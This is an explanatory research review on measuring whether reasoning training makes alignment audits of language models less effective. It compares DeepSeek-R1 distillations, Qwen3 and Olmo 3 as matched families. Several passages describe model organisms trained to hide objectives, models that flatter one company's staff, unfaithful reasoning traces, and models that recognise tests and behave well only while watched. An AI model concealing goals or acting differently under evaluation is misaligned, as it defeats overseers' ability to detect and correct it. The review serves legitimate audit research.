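# Using matched open-weight model families to measure how reasoning training affects alignment audits

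## What is an audit, and why might it fail on a reasoning model?

An alignment audit investigates an AI model to find hidden or unwanted behaviour that the model does not report. The models here are large language models, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Most safety testing puts such a model in a range of situations and checks whether it ever behaves badly. This works poorly for a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, or one whose bad behaviour needs a trigger nobody thought to try. An auditor has no list of bad behaviours to check for and must arrive at a claim such as "this model flatters people who work for one company".

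Claims like that are hard to check because nobody knows for certain which unwanted behaviours a commercial model has. If an audit finds nothing, the model may be clean or the method may not work. Researchers therefore test audits on *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to have a known unwanted behaviour. They can then compute an audit success rate, the share of audit runs, or of models, in which the auditor correctly identifies the planted behaviour.

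Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* is a good example of an audit. A team at the company trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about 52 invented errors of reward models, the automatic graders that score a chatbot's answers during training. One of the errors was giving recipes higher scores if they included chocolate. The team trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, and it exploited the other five as well, which is decent evidence that the separate habits came from a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. The team also trained the model never to admit this objective. Four groups of researchers who knew none of this then investigated the model. Three identified the objective, and one researcher in the best-performing group took only 90 minutes to find the training data that revealed it. The fourth group, the only one without access to the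 training data, failed. One experiment with four groups can't settle much, but an auditor from outside the company will usually lack that access too.

### Black-box and white-box tools

Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box tools read or change the model's activations, which are the numbers each layer computes for each token before the model chooses the next one.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a public set of 56 organisms with an AI agent as the auditor, provides examples of both. One organism gives Anthropic researchers nothing but praise and treats everybody else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposes this, because the auditor would have to happen to claim to work at Anthropic. A black-box technique called user persona sampling makes the model write the user's half of the conversation. This organism wrote users who introduced themselves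 as Anthropic staff, and the agent followed up on this. With a helper model to vary the prompts, the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it.

Another organism expresses scepticism about AI regulation whenever a conversation turns to specific legislation. The agent caught this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. The researchers then gave it a white-box tool called a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into "features", many of which match a recognisable topic. They ran 50 generic prompts through the organism, recorded the activations at one fixed layer, and gave the agent a filtered list of the active features. Some of these concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy, and it caught the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs. A linear probe is a simpler white-box tool, a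 classifier trained to detect one property from the activations, such as whether a statement is a lie.

### How a model comes to reason

Nearly all current language models start with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token of a vast body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually well-documented case from the Allen Institute for AI. Its models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more of selected mathematics, code and question-answering material, then on a further 50 to 100 billion to adapt them to long documents. The result is a *base model*, which does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that, given "What is the capital of France?", might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?"

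Post-training turns this into something people can use. Its usual stages, in order, are these:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to imitate example answers, token by token. After it, the question about France gets the answer "Paris".
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** uses pairs of answers, one better and one worse, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse.
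- **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** lets the model write its own answers to problems that a program can mark, such as a sum with a known result or code with test cases. It reinforces whatever led to a correct answer.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used RLVR to train its reasoning model. For each question, the model writes 16 answers. Each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are right. The right answers then get an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, and training makes every token in the right answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. The model also earns a second reward, of equal weight, for using the right tags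 to mark off its *chain of thought*, or reasoning trace, which is the text it writes before its final answer. Neither reward grades the content of that reasoning. Even so, when DeepSeek applied this method directly to a base model, the responses grew steadily longer, and the model began to check its own work and try alternatives.

Distillation can teach a model the same habit with less compute. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 samples from its large reasoning model, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems, and used them to train smaller models from other companies with plain SFT. The smaller models learned to reason by imitating these samples, and Guo and colleagues state that these models had no reinforcement learning stage of their own.

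*Reasoning training* covers both routes. A model's *recipe* is the whole sequence of training stages and data applied after pretraining, as distinct from its size, which is the number of adjustable weights (7B means seven billion). Four kinds of model come up throughout:

| Kind of model | Typical training after pretraining | Long trace before the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Base | None | No |
| Instruct | SFT, usually DPO, sometimes RLVR | No |
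| Distilled-reasoning | SFT on traces from a stronger reasoner | Yes |
| RL-trained reasoning | RLVR, usually after some SFT | Yes |

The labels are a more reliable guide to what a model does than to what it was trained on. Olmo 3 Instruct writes no reasoning trace, but *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that it went through the same SFT on reasoning traces as its reasoning counterpart, and also through RLVR.

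### The transfer gap

Scoring an audit method on model organisms makes sense only if the organisms resemble deployed models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to train your model organism* that most work takes this resemblance for granted. The *transfer gap* is the drop in a method's success rate from the models used to validate it to the models it is meant for. In a hypothetical example, a tool that succeeds in 60% of runs on its test organisms but would succeed in 20% on a deployed model has a transfer gap of 40 percentage points.

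Audit results on model organisms may not carry over to the models that most need auditing. Sheshadri and colleagues drew their main results from organisms built on a single instruct model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and they warn that tools may do better or worse on others. They also say that planting a behaviour by narrow fine-tuning alters a small and readable part of the network, so their organisms may be easier to audit than a model whose bad behaviour arose diffusely. The models that most need auditing are larger than these organisms and trained to reason. If a method fails on them, the cause could be how they were trained, or it could be their size, perhaps because a more capable model conceals better or has more places to store a behaviour.

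In existing models, size and training recipe are hard to separate as causes of an audit tool's failure. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) observes that leading laboratories increasingly use reinforcement learning on their largest models, while distillation is the standard way to make small reasoners. Laboratories distill small models because it gives better performance. When DeepSeek compared the two methods on a 32B model, the distilled version solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, and the version trained with reinforcement learning alone solved 47.0%. So an auditor who moves from a small open reasoner to a frontier one usually changes both size and recipe, and cannot tell which change made the tool fail.

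It is fairly clear that training can change audit results even when model size stays the same. Wang and colleagues took 80 released model organisms, all built on one 2B model and each with a hidden decision rule. They retrained each rule into the same starting model, using DPO instead of the original SFT, and tried nine tools on both versions. The logit lens, which translates a half-finished internal state into words, gained most on the organisms whose general ability had recovered most under the new training. That correlation explains about a quarter of the variation, and the experiment tested a change in how behaviours were planted rather than reasoning training.

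### What reasoning training could do to an audit

The most obvious change is that reasoning models write more. On a set of 2024 competition problems, Guo and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of thinking per problem, compared with 711 tokens of total output from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training. This ought to help a black-box auditor who can read the trace, because a model that works out its answer in writing may also write down its motive. How much it helps depends on whether the trace accurately records the model's reasoning. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when a model's activations show commitment to an answer with when its written reasoning reaches that answer, and the two agreed on only about three fifths of steps. In some cases the model appeared committed well before the text showed it. Such a trace can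 still reveal a behaviour, but a trace that doesn't mention the behaviour is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

Reasoning also moves computation to later tokens. An instruct model that replies in one word must have done most of its computation by the end of the question, so that is a sensible place to apply a probe. A reasoning model can do more of its computation later, while writing its trace. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) found that switching on a model's thinking mode, a setting that controls whether the same weights write a trace, nearly tripled the length of its output on hard science questions. With thinking off, the computation seemed to be compressed into fewer tokens, with a bigger change of internal state at each. A white-box tool that reads only the prompt can therefore miss relevant computation that happens two thousand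 tokens later. A tool that reads the whole trace has more chances to catch it, but also has far more irrelevant material to sift. This shift probably hurts an auditor who reuses a tool unchanged and might help one who adapts it.

Further training also alters a model's weights, so the same sentence produces different activations, and a probe or sparse autoencoder fitted to the instruct model may misread its reasoning sibling. This can only make these tools less accurate, though perhaps not by much. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) located the direction in activation space that separates "you are talking to a real user" from "you are talking to an AI evaluator" at four stages of Olmo 3. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity between the base model and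 the later stages was 0.72 at 7B and 0.83 at 32B. Among the SFT, DPO and final reasoning versions, it never fell below 0.998. For this concept in this family, a probe fitted after SFT would hardly need adjusting for the later stages.

Auditors should worry most that a trace gives a model room to consider whether it is being tested. Recognizing a test is called *evaluation awareness*. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) compared thinking and instruct variants of three large open models on 240 prompts, under an instruction stating that the model was helping a real user. The thinking variants detected evaluation more often in every pair, by 9.3 to 30.8 percentage points. In their traces, they picked up on details such as an "unusually structured specification" that the instruct variants explained away. The two models in each pair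 are the same size, so size cannot account for the difference. But the experiment asked the models to judge whether they were being evaluated, and spontaneous remarks are much rarer. When Heidari and colleagues scored answers to a standard honesty test, 93.9% of those from the 32B reasoning version of Olmo 3 contained no sign of awareness. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats counts of this kind as a lower bound, since a model may notice a test without saying so.

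A model that has spotted the audit may behave well until it ends, in which case every black-box tool returns a clean result. If the model writes its suspicion in the trace, the auditor at least has a warning not to trust the run. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model voiced such suspicions so often.

### Why the cause matters

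If most of the transfer gap comes from the training recipe, researchers without a large budget can study it today. They need a matched family, which is a set of released models with the same architecture, size and pretrained base that differ only in later training. They can plant the same behaviour in the instruct and reasoning models, run the same audit on both, and attribute any difference to the training. Ettinger and colleagues released checkpoints from every stage of Olmo 3, at 7B and 32B, so suitable models are available. Other researchers already use such comparisons to study model behaviour. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares distilled and reinforcement-learned models with matched instruct versions, and the specification-gaming study tests four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning. Researchers can use the same design to score audits, and if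 a tool fails on a 7B reasoning model, they can fix it on that model cheaply and publicly.

A size effect would be much harder to deal with. Small models would not show it, however carefully matched, so a method could pass every test at 7B and still fail on the larger models where audits matter most. Measuring the effect requires model organisms built on much larger models, which cost more to train and run. For the largest commercial systems, whose weights are not public, auditors need the developer's cooperation to run white-box tests.

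## Which open model families can be compared, and what differs between their members?

Comparing an instruct model with a reasoning model measures the effect of reasoning training only if that training is the main difference between them. To check this, a researcher has to find each model's *parent* (the model whose weights it started from) and list every training stage since. The three open families with enough published history for this are the DeepSeek-R1 distillations, Qwen3 and Olmo 3. All are useful for testing audits, but none offers a perfect match.

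### The DeepSeek-R1 distillations

DeepSeek's six distilled models started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and Meta's Llama 3 models, and each went through the 800,000 samples two or three times. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the parent of each one:

| Distilled model | Parent | Kind of parent | Initial learning rate | Instruct model of the same line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics base | 0.00010 | Sibling |
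| Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics base | 0.00008 | Sibling |
| Llama 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | General base | 0.00005 | Sibling |
| Qwen 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | General base | 0.00007 | Sibling |
| Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | General base | 0.00006 | Sibling |
| Llama 70B | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Instruct | 0.00002 | Parent |

The kind of parent changes with size, so comparing all six models does not isolate the effect of size. If an audit tool works on the 7B Qwen model and fails on the 14B one, the cause could be size or the switch from a mathematics model to a general one. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, is also five times higher for the smallest model than for the largest. The 14B and 32B Qwen models are the best pair for a size comparison because they have the same kind of parent, the same data and nearly the same learning rate.

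About 606,000 of the samples were mathematics or code, and nearly 178,000 were general material such as writing, translation and factual questions. DeepSeek took part of the general material from the training data of DeepSeek-V3, its ordinary chat model. A base model trained on this mixture learns to hold a conversation as well as to reason. If an audit tool works on the base model but not on the distilled model, either change could be the cause.

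The distilled models probably learned less about safety. The reasoning traces they were trained on came from an intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek added a reward for harmless answers only in a later stage of that model's training. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports no documented safety training for the distilled models. If a distilled model complies with harmful requests more readily than the instruct model does, an auditor may report this compliance and miss the behaviour the researchers planted.

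DeepSeek left reinforcement learning on the distilled models to other researchers. In *Light-R1* (2025), one team trained DeepSeek's 14B distilled model on 3,000 more examples and then applied reinforcement learning. Comparing the model before and after reinforcement learning isolates the effect of that step at a fixed size, whereas comparing the final model with DeepSeek's original also includes the effect of the extra examples. Other researchers had improved the 1.5B distilled model with reinforcement learning, but the Light-R1 team struggled to reproduce those gains at 14B with the same recipe. Applying reinforcement learning at several sizes may therefore require a different recipe for each, in which case size and recipe would again vary together. The 32B model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone would be an ideal counterpart to its 32B distilled model, but DeepSeek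 does not list it among its released weights.

DeepSeek's own 671B models are also a matched family, all trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek-V3 is the instruct version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning alone, and DeepSeek-R1 had two rounds of SFT and two of reinforcement learning. The models' size makes them the closest match to the models that most need auditing, but DeepSeek's example setup uses 16 data-centre GPUs to run one of them. An audit that relies on asking R1-Zero questions may also fail simply because the model often doesn't follow instructions. On a standard instruction-following test, it followed every instruction in only 46.6% of prompts, compared with 86.1% for V3 and 83.3% for R1.

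### Parent or sibling?

Researchers often compare a distillation with the instruct model of the same size. For five of the six sizes, the two models are siblings. DeepSeek trained the distillation and Alibaba or Meta trained the instruct model, both from the same base model.

Comparing a distilled model with a model it wasn't trained from can mislead. For example, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested whether models write longer reasoning on problems that take people longer to solve. The average correlation between reasoning length and human reaction times was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.34 for the six distillations and 0.53 for the six matching instruct models. Hu and colleagues label the instruct models "pre-distillation" and conclude that distillation overwrote efficient habits the models already had. That could be right for the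 70B model, which was distilled from an instruct model. The other five were distilled from base models, which the study left out, so they never had the instruct models' habits to lose. For those five, the result shows only that DeepSeek's training produced a less human-like pattern of effort than Alibaba's or Meta's did.

Instruct models were chosen for a good reason, though. A base model barely follows instructions, so comparing against one would mix the effects of learning to chat with those of learning to reason. Auditors who need to interview the model have the same problem, so for black-box tools the instruct sibling is usually the more practical comparator. The result still has to be interpreted carefully. Suppose an auditing agent catches a planted behaviour in 70% of runs on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and in 40% on the 8B distillation. The 30-point gap reflects all the differences between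 Meta's training recipe and DeepSeek's, including but not limited to the reasoning traces. For a white-box tool such as a linear probe, which can run on a base model's activations, the base parent is the better comparator because it shows whether the tool still works after the training that produced the distillation.

Sources disagree about the parent of the 8B Llama distillation of DeepSeek-R1. NVIDIA, which offers the model on its platform, lists the instruct model, but DeepSeek, which trained it, lists the base model in the *DeepSeek-R1* model card. The 7B distillation can also be matched with the wrong model. Its sibling is Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the better-known Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is more distantly related.

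According to the same model card, DeepSeek slightly changed the distilled models' configurations and tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens), so a researcher should check that both models receive the same tokens before comparing activations. DeepSeek also advises users to avoid system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. It recommends forcing each reply to begin with reasoning because its R1 models sometimes skip it, and an audit that doesn't do this may test replies produced without reasoning.

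The 70B distillation is a useful exception because its parent, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, is the model on which Sheshadri and colleagues built the main AuditBench organisms. A researcher could plant the same behaviours in the distillation, rerun the audits and compare success rates between two models that differ mainly in whether they were trained on DeepSeek's 800,000 samples. This would probably be the cleanest before-and-after test among the six, although it covers only one size and the samples also include general chat.

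Researchers can also train their own comparison models. Hugging Face's *OpenR1 Distill 7B* is an open replication of the 7B distillation, trained on 350,000 verified traces from DeepSeek-R1. Its parent is a copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B adjusted to handle longer texts. Researchers could fine-tune an instruct model on these traces to get a true before-and-after pair. A better design would fine-tune one base model twice, once on the full samples and once on the same samples with the reasoning removed. Both versions would learn from the same questions and answers, but only one would learn to write traces.

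### Qwen3

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes six ordinary models, from 0.6B to 32B parameters, and two mixture-of-experts models, of 30B and 235B, which use only some of their weights for each token. All eight have a thinking mode. The software switches it off by starting the model's reply with an empty reasoning block, which the model has learned to follow with a direct answer.

Turning thinking on and off in the same model lets auditors compare the two modes with identical weights. If a tool works with thinking off and fails with it on, and all other settings are equal, the reasoning trace causes the failure. But the comparison doesn't show how reasoning training changed the weights, because both modes use the weights after that training.

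For the same reason, a Qwen3 model with thinking off is a poor substitute for an instruct model that never learned to reason. *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) trains student models to imitate a teacher. It uses Qwen3 base models as students because a Qwen3 model with thinking off could improve either by learning from the teacher or by starting to use its existing reasoning ability despite the switch. Similarly, an auditor who finds that a tool fails equally in both modes can't rule out reasoning training as the cause, since it may have broken the tool in both.

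How a Qwen3 model learned to reason depends on its size. The two flagships, at 32B and 235B, went through four stages:

1. SFT on reasoning traces, with answers from QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen reasoning model.
2. Reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers.
3. SFT on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning, which creates the two modes.
4. Reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of general task.

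The smaller models skipped these stages. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the models from 0.6B to 14B and the 30B mixture-of-experts model learned both modes from the flagships by distillation. In the first phase, the small model imitated answers that a larger model had written in each mode. In the second, the small model wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities for each next token towards the larger model's. If the larger model gave the word "wait" a 60% chance of coming next and the small one gave it 20%, the update would raise the small model's figure. Formally, this training minimises the KL divergence, which measures how far the two models' probabilities are from each other. DeepSeek's distillations had no such second phase, so an audit result from one family's distilled models may not hold for the other's.

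Qwen3 switches from distillation to reinforcement learning between 14B and 32B, so comparing those sizes confounds size with training recipe, which a matched family should prevent. If an auditing tool works up to 14B and fails at 32B, the change in recipe could be the cause. The five dense models from 0.6B to 14B are a much better series for testing the effect of size because they share the same two distillation phases. Their teachers may still differ, since either flagship could have been used.

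The 32B model also has no public base model. The Qwen team published test scores for one, but Ettinger and colleagues note that the team never released it. Outside researchers therefore can't measure what the flagship recipe changed at that size.

The Qwen team later made separate Instruct and Thinking models. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a version of Qwen3 that also reads images, covers such pairs at 2B, 4B and 8B. It also includes test scores for a text-only 4B pair, Instruct-2507 and Thinking-2507. Using separate models removes the worry that a thinking switch doesn't fully separate the two modes, but the instruct models may still have had some reasoning training. On a 2025 mathematics competition, the original 4B model without thinking solved 19.1% of the problems, and Instruct-2507 solved 47.4%. Such a large improvement at the same size suggests that Instruct-2507 also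 learned from reasoning data or from reinforcement learning on mathematics, though the scores alone can't prove it.

### Olmo 3

Olmo 3 has the fullest records of the three families because the Allen Institute released the training data as well as the checkpoints. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traces the history of 13 of the 7B checkpoints.

Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version, started from the base model. At 7B, its SFT used about 2.3 million reasoning traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. For DPO, the better answer in each pair came from Qwen3 32B and the worse one from Qwen3 0.6B, both with thinking on. RLVR then used about 105,000 prompts. Researchers can run the same audit after each of these stages to find where a tool stops working, which neither of the other families allows. At 32B, the final model has two versions, Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3.1 Think.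 The second had a longer run of reinforcement learning, so researchers can compare the two to test whether more reinforcement learning makes an audit harder.

Olmo 3 Instruct started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, which had already been trained on reasoning traces. It was then trained on about 2.2 million examples without reasoning traces, followed by DPO with thinking off, and then RLVR. Both models therefore learned to write long traces, and Instruct later learned to answer without them, so it can't serve as a baseline that never learned to reason.

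The ability seems to have survived, or at least to have come back easily. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32B Instruct model solved 8.2% of problems in a 2025 mathematics competition after SFT and 57.9% at the end of its training. The previous generation's 32B instruct model, Olmo 2, solved 0.9%. Some of that difference must come from better pretraining and from RLVR. Still, an auditor who treats Olmo 3 Instruct as a simple chat model is likely to underestimate its reasoning ability.

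*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* also tests the Think models with an empty reasoning block, to separate the effect of writing a reasoning trace from that of the trained weights. Auditors can use this method, but they should interpret the results more cautiously than Qwen3's, because Olmo 3 Think was not trained to answer in this format and may behave oddly for that reason alone.

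Olmo 3 RL-Zero is the best option for studying reinforcement learning by itself. The Olmo team applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) directly to the 7B base model, training separate versions for mathematics, code, instruction-following and general tasks. They also removed overlaps between the RLVR data and the pretraining data. Comparing RL-Zero with its base model isolates the effect of RLVR, but there is no 32B version to check whether that effect changes with model size.

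Comparisons between the 7B and 32B Olmo 3 models are fairly clean. The 32B base model had 100 billion tokens of long-document training, twice as many as the 7B, and the team published separate Think datasets for the two sizes. These differences are minor compared with the change of training method within Qwen3. The larger limitation is that two sizes are too few to show a trend.

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) extends the line to an architecture that combines attention layers with recurrent ones. Its preliminary Instruct version went through SFT on reasoning traces, then SFT without them, then DPO, with no reinforcement learning. The last two stages used the same data as Olmo 3 Instruct. Auditors could compare this version with the Olmo 3 Instruct checkpoint saved after DPO to see whether a white-box tool depends on the architecture. It is no better than Olmo 3 Instruct as a reasoning-free control,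 since post-training for both began with reasoning traces.

The main comparisons are these:

| Model | Parent | Stages applied | Sizes | What a comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distillations | Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math or Llama 3.1 base | SFT | 1.5B, 7B, 8B, 14B, 32B | With parent: reasoning and chat training together |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, Llama 70B | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | SFT | 70B | With parent: DeepSeek's samples |
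| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | RLVR | 671B | With parent: RLVR |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | SFT and reinforcement learning, twice each | 671B | With DeepSeek-V3: two whole recipes |
| Smaller Qwen3 models | Qwen3 base | Two-phase distillation | 0.6B to 14B, 30B | Thinking on or off: the trace. Between 0.6B and 14B: mostly size |
| Qwen3 flagships | Qwen3 base (unreleased at 32B) | SFT, RLVR, SFT, general reinforcement learning | 32B, 235B | Thinking on or off: the trace |
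| Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3 base | SFT, DPO, RLVR | 7B, 32B | Between checkpoints: each stage |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Olmo 3 Think after SFT | SFT, DPO, RLVR | 7B, 32B | With Think: dropping or keeping the trace |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | Olmo 3 base | RLVR | 7B | With parent: RLVR |

The three families are not fully independent because some of their training data came from the same models. QwQ-32B supplied traces for both Qwen3 and Olmo 3, DeepSeek-R1 supplied traces for Olmo 3 as well as for its own distillations, and Qwen3 models generated the DPO pairs for Olmo 3. If an audit tool fails on all three families, the cause may be the reasoning style of a few teacher models. The same failure might not occur in models from a company that trains its reasoning models from scratch.

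### Reasoning data in base and instruct models

The base model isn't necessarily a control without reasoning data either. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and thinking traces into Olmo 3's midtraining, the second of its three pretraining stages, to prepare the model for later training. Both the 7B and 32B base models had therefore seen thinking traces before post-training.

Qwen3's base models were prepared in a similar way. The second stage of their pretraining covered about 5 trillion tokens, with a larger share of science, code, reasoning and synthetic text. The Qwen team used earlier Qwen models to write trillions of tokens of synthetic pretraining data, including instructions and question-answer pairs. The team has not released the data, so outsiders can't count how many long reasoning traces it contains.

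DeepSeek trained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not set out to include reasoning data. But it found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and it states that the base model saw a significant amount of reasoning data. Any model trained on a recent copy of the web is likely to have the same problem.

Using an older base model is one way to avoid earlier exposure to reasoning traces. DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math-7B to test whether reinforcement learning could produce reasoning without such exposure, because the model came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first of the modern reasoning models. After reinforcement learning, it solved 22.3% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, while the instruct version solved 7.9%. Llama 3.1 also predates o1, which makes the 8B Llama distillation and its parent attractive for auditors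 who want a base model with less exposure. Llama 3.1's pretraining data surely included worked solutions to mathematics problems, but probably few long traces like those produced by modern reasoning models.

Olmo 3 allows another approach, because its developers released the checkpoint from before midtraining. A researcher could give one copy of that checkpoint ordinary instruction training and another copy reasoning training, and plant the same behaviour in both. This would take more work than downloading two finished models, and both copies would be weaker than the released ones. But it would come closer than any pair in the table to a comparison between a model with reasoning training and one without.

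Without such a control, most comparisons measure the effect of *more* reasoning training on a model that has already had some, which probably makes the effect look smaller than it is. If a probe works equally well on Olmo 3 Instruct and Olmo 3 Think, reasoning training may be harmless to probes, or the damage may have happened in the SFT stage that both models share. Heidari and colleagues found very similar evaluation-awareness directions across the SFT, DPO and final versions of Olmo 3, but this result has the same limitation because all three versions had already trained on reasoning traces. A large difference between Instruct and Think would be more informative, because it would have appeared despite all they have in common.

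## What do distillation and reinforcement learning change in a model, and how much?

Comparing two models can reveal an effect of reasoning training only if that training changed the model enough. If reinforcement learning barely changes a model, an audit tool will score about the same on the model and its parent, even if heavier training would make the tool fail.

The problem is worse for some comparisons than for others because "reasoning training" covers two very different treatments. Distillation changes a model's internals a lot. Reinforcement learning usually changes them much less, at least in the amounts open developers have used, but it can still greatly change what the model writes.

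### Imitation and reward

In distillation, the student model assigns a probability, p, to each token in the teacher's trace, and training pushes up the student's score for that token in proportion to 1 − p. If the student already gave the token a 95% chance, the push is 0.05. If the teacher wrote "Wait" where the student gave that word a 0.1% chance, the push is 0.999, about 20 times stronger. Distillation therefore pushes hardest on the tokens the student was least likely to write.

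RLVR trains a model on text it writes itself. Leaving aside refinements, the push on each token is the answer's advantage multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. This push tends to be small because the model mostly writes tokens with a high p. The advantages in a group of answers to the same question add up to zero, so a phrase that is equally common in right and wrong answers gets roughly no net push. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect. RLVR also can't reinforce a habit that never appears in the model's own answers.

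Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested whether the source of the text explains the smaller change in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. They ran SFT on a 7B Qwen model using correct answers that the model had written itself, and 91.2% of its weights stayed the same. In two other models, DPO on text unlike the model's own output left only about 7% of the weights unchanged. A penalty for drifting from the starting model, which many reinforcement learning recipes include, made almost no difference (69.8% unchanged with it, 68.8% without). The source of the text therefore matters more than whether the algorithm counts as reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's DPO stage uses answers written by Qwen3 models, so it could well change more weights than the RLVR stage that follows.

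### How far the weights and activations move

Mukherjee and colleagues compared released models before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning (in which they include DPO) left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while ordinary SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The changed weights were spread across nearly every layer, so an auditor can't assume that reinforcement learning left the layer a tool reads unchanged.

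Part of this contrast comes from rounding. Most models store their weights in a 16-bit format called BF16, which can't record a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.02, for example, has to move by roughly 0.00008 before the stored number changes. Reinforcement learning uses low learning rates to stay stable. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes the unchanged weights to the combination of these low rates and BF16 rounding, and notes that the pattern disappears when developers train entirely in 32-bit precision. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) gives rounding a smaller role, arguing that it makes the pattern more visible but that reinforcement learning itself also tends to avoid the weights that carry the main structure of the pretrained network.

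This dispute doesn't matter much for an audit, because a model released in BF16 runs on the rounded weights, and a change lost to rounding can't affect an audit tool. The bigger weakness of these counts is that they treat tiny and large changes alike.

Activations give a more direct measure, since white-box tools read them. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared four base models with their DeepSeek-R1 distillations, using prompts drawn from a set of 450 safe and unsafe requests. The average cosine similarity between base and distilled activations ranged from 0.79 to 0.96, depending on the pair. For versions of the same four base models trained with reinforcement learning, taken from the open SimpleRL-Zoo collection, the similarity to the base was at least 0.9998, and the activations differed by only 0.6% to 1.8% of their size.

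Those figures correspond to angles of 16 to 38 degrees for distillation and about one degree for reinforcement learning. They come from a preliminary run with incomplete records. Tsatsos left the reinforcement-learned models out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes, and states in the appendix that these checkpoints are not evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

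Another reason not to read too much into the one-degree figure is that it describes activations on the prompt, before the model has started to reason. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens afterwards. They trained a 4B Qwen3 base model with reinforcement learning, which raised its accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10% to 19.3%. Then they let the base model write the answers, substituting the trained model's token only where the two models' most likely next tokens differed. These substitutions affected about 4% of positions but raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the full gain.

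Those few tokens changed the text that followed. The average answer grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, although the base model still wrote 96% of it. Forcing the base model to open with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain. A model trained with reinforcement learning can therefore look almost identical to its base model on average and still behave quite differently. This suggests that auditors who average over a whole trace could miss changes they would find by examining the tokens where the two models disagree.

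### What is new in the model?

A model might learn when to use abilities it already had, or it might acquire new ones. A new ability seems more likely to cause errors in a tool built on the older model, but measuring how much the model changed doesn't show whether it gained one.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. For each reasoning model, they used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences in its traces into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a direction in the base model's activations that brings out that behaviour. They then had the base model solve mathematics problems, and whenever its next token differed from the reasoning model's, they used the reasoning model's activations to choose which direction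 to add.

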